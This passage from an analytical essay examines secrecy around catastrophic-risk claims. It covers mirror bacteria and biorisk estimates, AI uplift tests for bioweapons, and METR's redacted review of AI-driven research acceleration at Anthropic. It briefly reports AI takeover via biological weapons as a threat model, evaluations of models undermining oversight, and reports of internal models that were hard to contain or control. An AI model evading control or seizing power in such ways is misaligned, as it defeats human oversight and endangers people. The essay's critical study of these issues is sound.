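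Lewis urged caution partly because nobody can take back a disclosure. Someone replied that silence can be irreversible too, if a dangerous technology becomes entrenched in the meantime. They couldn't think of an example in biotechnology, but mirror life seems to be one.

Publication let critics examine the argument in detail. Slides hosted by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, quote page 159 of the technical report, on single-celled predators called protists, and respond that many protists eat indiscriminately and might well eat mirror bacteria. They also call for experiments on whether mirror organisms would have any advantage in the wild. The biologist Richard Lenski presented the case for concern to the same body in *Mirror Bacteria Pose Unique and Extreme Risks*, and disclosed that he was a co-author of the paper and an unpaid adviser to a fund set up to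 address the risk. *Mirror bacteria report call for a global discussion about possible risks* (2024) announced further events in France, Britain and Singapore to scrutinise the findings, although several of the paper's authors were helping to plan them.

One forum writer, who is not a biologist, had put the risk from mirror bacteria at effectively zero. After reading the report, the writer estimated a chance of about 10% that the bacteria would prove a large-scale threat if somebody made them. The writer went no higher because several separate uncertainties would all have to turn out badly, and because many newly identified dangers turn out to be overblown. Other readers can disagree with each of these steps, and can see that an overall estimate must also include the chance that anyone will make mirror bacteria. If that chance were one in ten this century, the writer's figure would imply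 about a 1% risk of a global catastrophe, and a lower risk of an existential one.

The implications of mirror bacteria for the threats that remain secret are less clear. If they were what Thorstad's contacts had in mind in July 2023, the details became publishable within a year and a half. If they weren't, the episode still shows that a threat that sounds far-fetched can survive serious examination, which is some reason to think it more likely that another undisclosed case is strong. But the group published because accidents were likely and misuse was difficult. A weapon that only a malicious person would build, and could build cheaply, would meet neither condition, so it would stay secret whether the evidence for it was strong or weak.

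RAND, a US research organisation, has since proposed a more systematic way to make such decisions in *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025). Researchers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales. The scores place a project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk, and an independent body reviews the judgements. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies heavily on self-regulation, which can fail. Its reviewers would decide whether a finding is safe to publish, whereas Thorstad wanted a reviewer to decide whether a risk estimate is right, though the same people could perhaps do both.

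### Snyder-Beattie's breakdown of the risk

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, has also begun to explain his views in public. *The Four Pillars*, which he published as ASB (2025), proposes defences including protective equipment, detection and "biohardening", which means making buildings harder for pathogens to spread through. He then wrote a two-part forum series on where catastrophic biological risk comes from. He says the series is meant to share his worldview, and not mainly to persuade sceptics.

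Some of his views are closer to Thorstad's position than Ord's chapter might suggest. He has come to think that biological threats, even exotic ones, are unlikely to cause human extinction directly. He now believes most existential biorisk comes from indirect routes, such as a collapse from which industrial civilisation can't recover, or an AI system using biological weapons to take over.

Readers can check much of his reasoning. He assigns less than 1% of the risk to attacks that would make the Earth uninhabitable, and notes that if all photosynthesis stopped tomorrow, the oxygen would last more than 1,000 years. He assigns less than 5% to attacks on agriculture, partly because a colleague's 132-page report found that people could make food from natural gas for hundreds of millions of survivors. He attributes the rest, more than 95%, to pathogens that infect people. Any such pathogen has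 to enter the body, so he thinks respirators and air filters could block most of them, including ones nobody has thought of, and an engineer could test that claim without knowing the secret threat models.

His breakdown by culprit is much harder to check, and he says it rests more on "vibes and heuristics". He attributes about 5% of the risk to accidents by well-intentioned scientists, and the only such project he knows of that could cause a catastrophe without malice is work on mirror bacteria. He thinks most of the risk comes from terrorists and other non-state groups. He accepts that bioterrorism has so far been rare and feeble, but puts this down to technological limits that AI may remove. The researchers Thorstad cites doubt that terrorists even want to use biological weapons for mass killing.

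All these percentages are shares of a total, so a reader could accept them all and still think the total is 3% or 0.003%. Snyder-Beattie also argues that defences against particular diseases are unreliable, because a determined attacker can break the assumptions behind them. He cites already public examples from the Soviet weapons programme and says there are numerous others he won't describe.

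## AI-risk claims that rest on undisclosed reasoning

In his posts on AI, Thorstad criticizes arguments that anyone can read. Joseph Carlsmith published his report on power-seeking AI in full, with a probability for each premise. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, came with the forecasts it was based on. Thorstad finds both unconvincing, but their reasoning is public, so his objection to secrecy does not apply to either.

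Thorstad directs his objection at biorisk. Others have made similar complaints about AI, in one case four years before his posts on biorisk. Their complaints apply only where someone asks the public to accept a claim about AI while keeping the grounds private. This has happened with forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, tests of whether models help people make biological weapons, and evidence about companies' unreleased models.

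### Reasons that might speed up AI

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit, was one of the first organisations to work on the dangers of advanced AI. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would keep most new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He worried that some of the work could help others build powerful AI sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without first asking whether it was safe to share.

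This policy covered research results, which differ from the grounds for a forecast. An organisation can keep an algorithm secret and still argue openly that AI will be dangerous, and MIRI's staff had published such arguments for years.

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, criticised the use of secret grounds for a forecast in *The AI Timelines Scam*, a blog post from July 2019. She describes an unnamed AI organisation that expects human-level AI within 20 years and keeps many of its reasons secret because they would help others build such a system even sooner. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, since nobody could disprove it, and Taylor thought this was the most likely explanation. She points out that predictions of imminent AI attract funding. Her charge is much stronger than Thorstad's, since he accuses nobody of lying.

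MIRI shifted its main effort to policy and public communication in 2024. In 2025, Soares and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, set out their case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so sceptics can now dispute a published argument. A forecast of 20 years also looks much less extreme than it did in 2019. That weakens Taylor's inference that the organisation was probably lying, although a forecast can prove accurate even if the secret reasons for it were bad.

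### Tests for help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*. Its staff had spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing what a model could tell someone who wanted to cause harm. They concluded that models could sometimes give expert-level answers and that the danger could become serious within two or three years. They withheld the details as too sensitive, so readers could not check the questions or the answers.

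Companies disclosed more in 2025, in the system cards they publish alongside new models. For Claude Opus 4, released that May, Anthropic described a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had a version of the model without safeguards scored 63%. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold, and it applied stricter protections. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence.

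Readers can use results like these to question a company's decision. For example, a reader who thinks a 63% score on a written plan is a poor guide to what someone could do in a laboratory may find the safeguards premature. But the company still designs the test, chooses what to publish and reports its own conclusion. Even if it does all this honestly, the score doesn't give the probability of an attack.

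Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to supply that step for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. Luca Righetti works at GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI policy. His model has six parameters:

- how many people have a given level of training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
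- how far security measures would stop them
- what share would try in a given year
- how often an attack would grow into an epidemic
- how many people would die

He then asks what would happen if AI systems passed two tests. They would pass the first if a randomised trial found that AI enables a further 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to synthesise influenza. They would pass the second if an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, and all the figures assume no further safeguards.

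| | Without the AI advance | With the AI advance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic per year, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

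Righetti's central estimate is an increase of 12,000 expected deaths a year, which he values at about $100 billion. If AI also helped people discover dangerous viruses, he thinks the total could reach 50,000 deaths a year.

Because the model is public, readers can question its figures. Righetti gives 2.5 million deaths as the toll of an epidemic that takes off, and 1.05% of that is about 26,000, not 14,000. The figures probably differ because they summarise very lopsided simulations, where averages and medians are far apart. Righetti also provides a web application in which anyone can replace his assumptions. Someone who thinks terrorists rarely want biological weapons, as the researchers Thorstad cites do, can lower the share who would try and see how much risk is left.

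Righetti thanks Lewis, Bakerlee and Alexanian, among others, for discussions. All three defend withholding information. They may not endorse his numbers, but their help suggests that cautious specialists can contribute to a public estimate without giving attackers instructions, since a sceptic mostly needs a few rates and the reasons for them.

His figures provide little evidence about existential risk, though. The upper end of his range for deaths in a single epidemic is 10 million, while Lewis guesses that it would take 800 million to threaten civilisation. Someone who believes the existential risk is above 1% must have a worse scenario in mind, whose details might be much harder to publish.

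### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic argues in *When AI builds itself* that AI is already speeding up AI development, based partly on previously unreported internal data. If AI systems take over enough of this work, they could eventually design their own successors with little human involvement. Many people worried about AI consider this one of the most dangerous possibilities.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company wants outsiders to check claims about its models. It says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the information and publish their conclusions. Thorstad proposed this kind of closed review for biorisk. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit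 that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

METR had earlier reviewed a February 2026 risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the evidence in the report inadequate because the main staff survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic had also relied substantially on evidence it did not publish, and METR did not review whether leaving it out was appropriate.

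The next review was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held around fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

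METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by explaining its redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it described each important redaction at least in outline.

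Readers can still examine the benchmark evidence. METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one score, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gives 1.4, so Anthropic's earlier progress may have looked slower than it was. On this evidence alone, a reader could reasonably doubt that the pace of progress has doubled.

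METR's reasons for thinking that AI explains most of the continued speed-up are harder to assess because Anthropic redacted them, as Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing. Outsiders would most want to see these parts because they bear on whether the acceleration will continue.

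Cotra's calculation shows how much an estimate can depend on its assumptions. A model's capabilities come from training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to supply all the extra speed. If methods supplied a share s of earlier progress, they must improve 1 + (a − 1)/s times as fast for overall progress to go a times as fast. Cotra thinks doubling overall progress requires methods to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which corresponds to a share between two thirds and a half. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding better methods, so labour has to speed up by roughly the square of that number.

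Applying the same assumptions to METR's whole range gives very different pictures of the company.

| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in better methods | Implied speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.45 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Cotra widens the middle range to between 4 and 9 to allow for uncertainty about AI's share, then raises her guess to about 10 because each new idea takes more work than the last. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence. AI would be a very useful tool at 1.3 times, while at 3 times the company would be doing decades of work in a year or two. The redacted evidence might well narrow that range, but outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment of where in it the true figure probably lies.

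### Secrecy that hides risk

Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is close to the reasoning Taylor mocked in 2019, except that an outside team has now seen the evidence and published a verdict. The explanation is consistent with two motives that are hard to separate, because a company that thinks faster AI progress is dangerous would redact much the same things as one that wants to stay ahead of its competitors. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a post in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both reasons and admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

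Taylor suspected people of using secrecy to exaggerate, but METR found the opposite in Anthropic's case. As Brinsa recounts, the company's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had sped up research considerably but had less than doubled its pace. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both versions are defensible as worded, but the public one would have left readers with a lower estimate than the company's own staff had.

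The difference between just under two and two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, the company meets it if it observes or expects progress, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had just written in a securities filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold for dramatic acceleration. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and not on what it had observed. The change may have had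 nothing to do with METR's review.

A company in this position has reasons to overstate its claims and reasons to understate them. Rapid progress impresses investors, and Anthropic was disclosing its finances to them at the time. Warning about its own technology can also make a company look powerful and responsible. But crossing a threshold can bring extra obligations and attract regulators, and publishing the evidence would help competitors. So outsiders can't correct for the bias by simply assuming that the company's claims are too strong, or too weak.

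### How independent the reviewer is

A closed review requires readers to trust the reviewer instead of the company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has not earned that trust. By METR's account, some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. It refuses money from the companies it evaluates but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It has about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

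Gyges also traces METR's funding. METR's recent income includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving may also have helped set the norms of secrecy in effective altruist biosecurity, so someone who distrusts insiders in either biosecurity or AI risk may not be much reassured by insiders in the other field.

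METR has so far behaved better than this would suggest. It told readers that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate and that the August report understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding did not simply confirm its expectations. Still, METR agreed in both reviews that the immediate risk of catastrophe was low. Nobody knows whether the arrangement would still work if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

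METR also did not check everything. Anthropic could decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it expected. Brinsa writes that METR worked from records and interviews and never asked to try the unreleased models. Its verdict therefore concerns how fast the models are improving and provides much less information about how they behave.

### OpenAI's assessors and the employees' warnings

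OpenAI's assessors may learn more about behaviour. In November 2026 the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour.

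This is less than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged "employee level" access for outside researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can better judge how far to trust a clean result if they know what the reviewer could not examine.

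Eight days after OpenAI's announcement, Axios published a claim that no reviewer had checked. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It also reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

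Like Thorstad's contacts, the employees are worried about things that outsiders haven't seen. Their claims probably deserve somewhat more weight, because they describe tests of systems that exist, and because alarming news about unreleased products could cost the employees money if they own shares. But "many" could mean a few dozen people or most of the staff, and readers can't see which tests went badly or how badly. Apollo Research plans to examine whether OpenAI's models subvert controls when the company uses them internally, so it may eventually be able to confirm or contradict part of the employees' account.

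Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators would then see the redacted evidence without Anthropic choosing the reviewer or deciding what to remove. That would be closer to the government review Thorstad suggested for biorisk than anything either company has agreed to.
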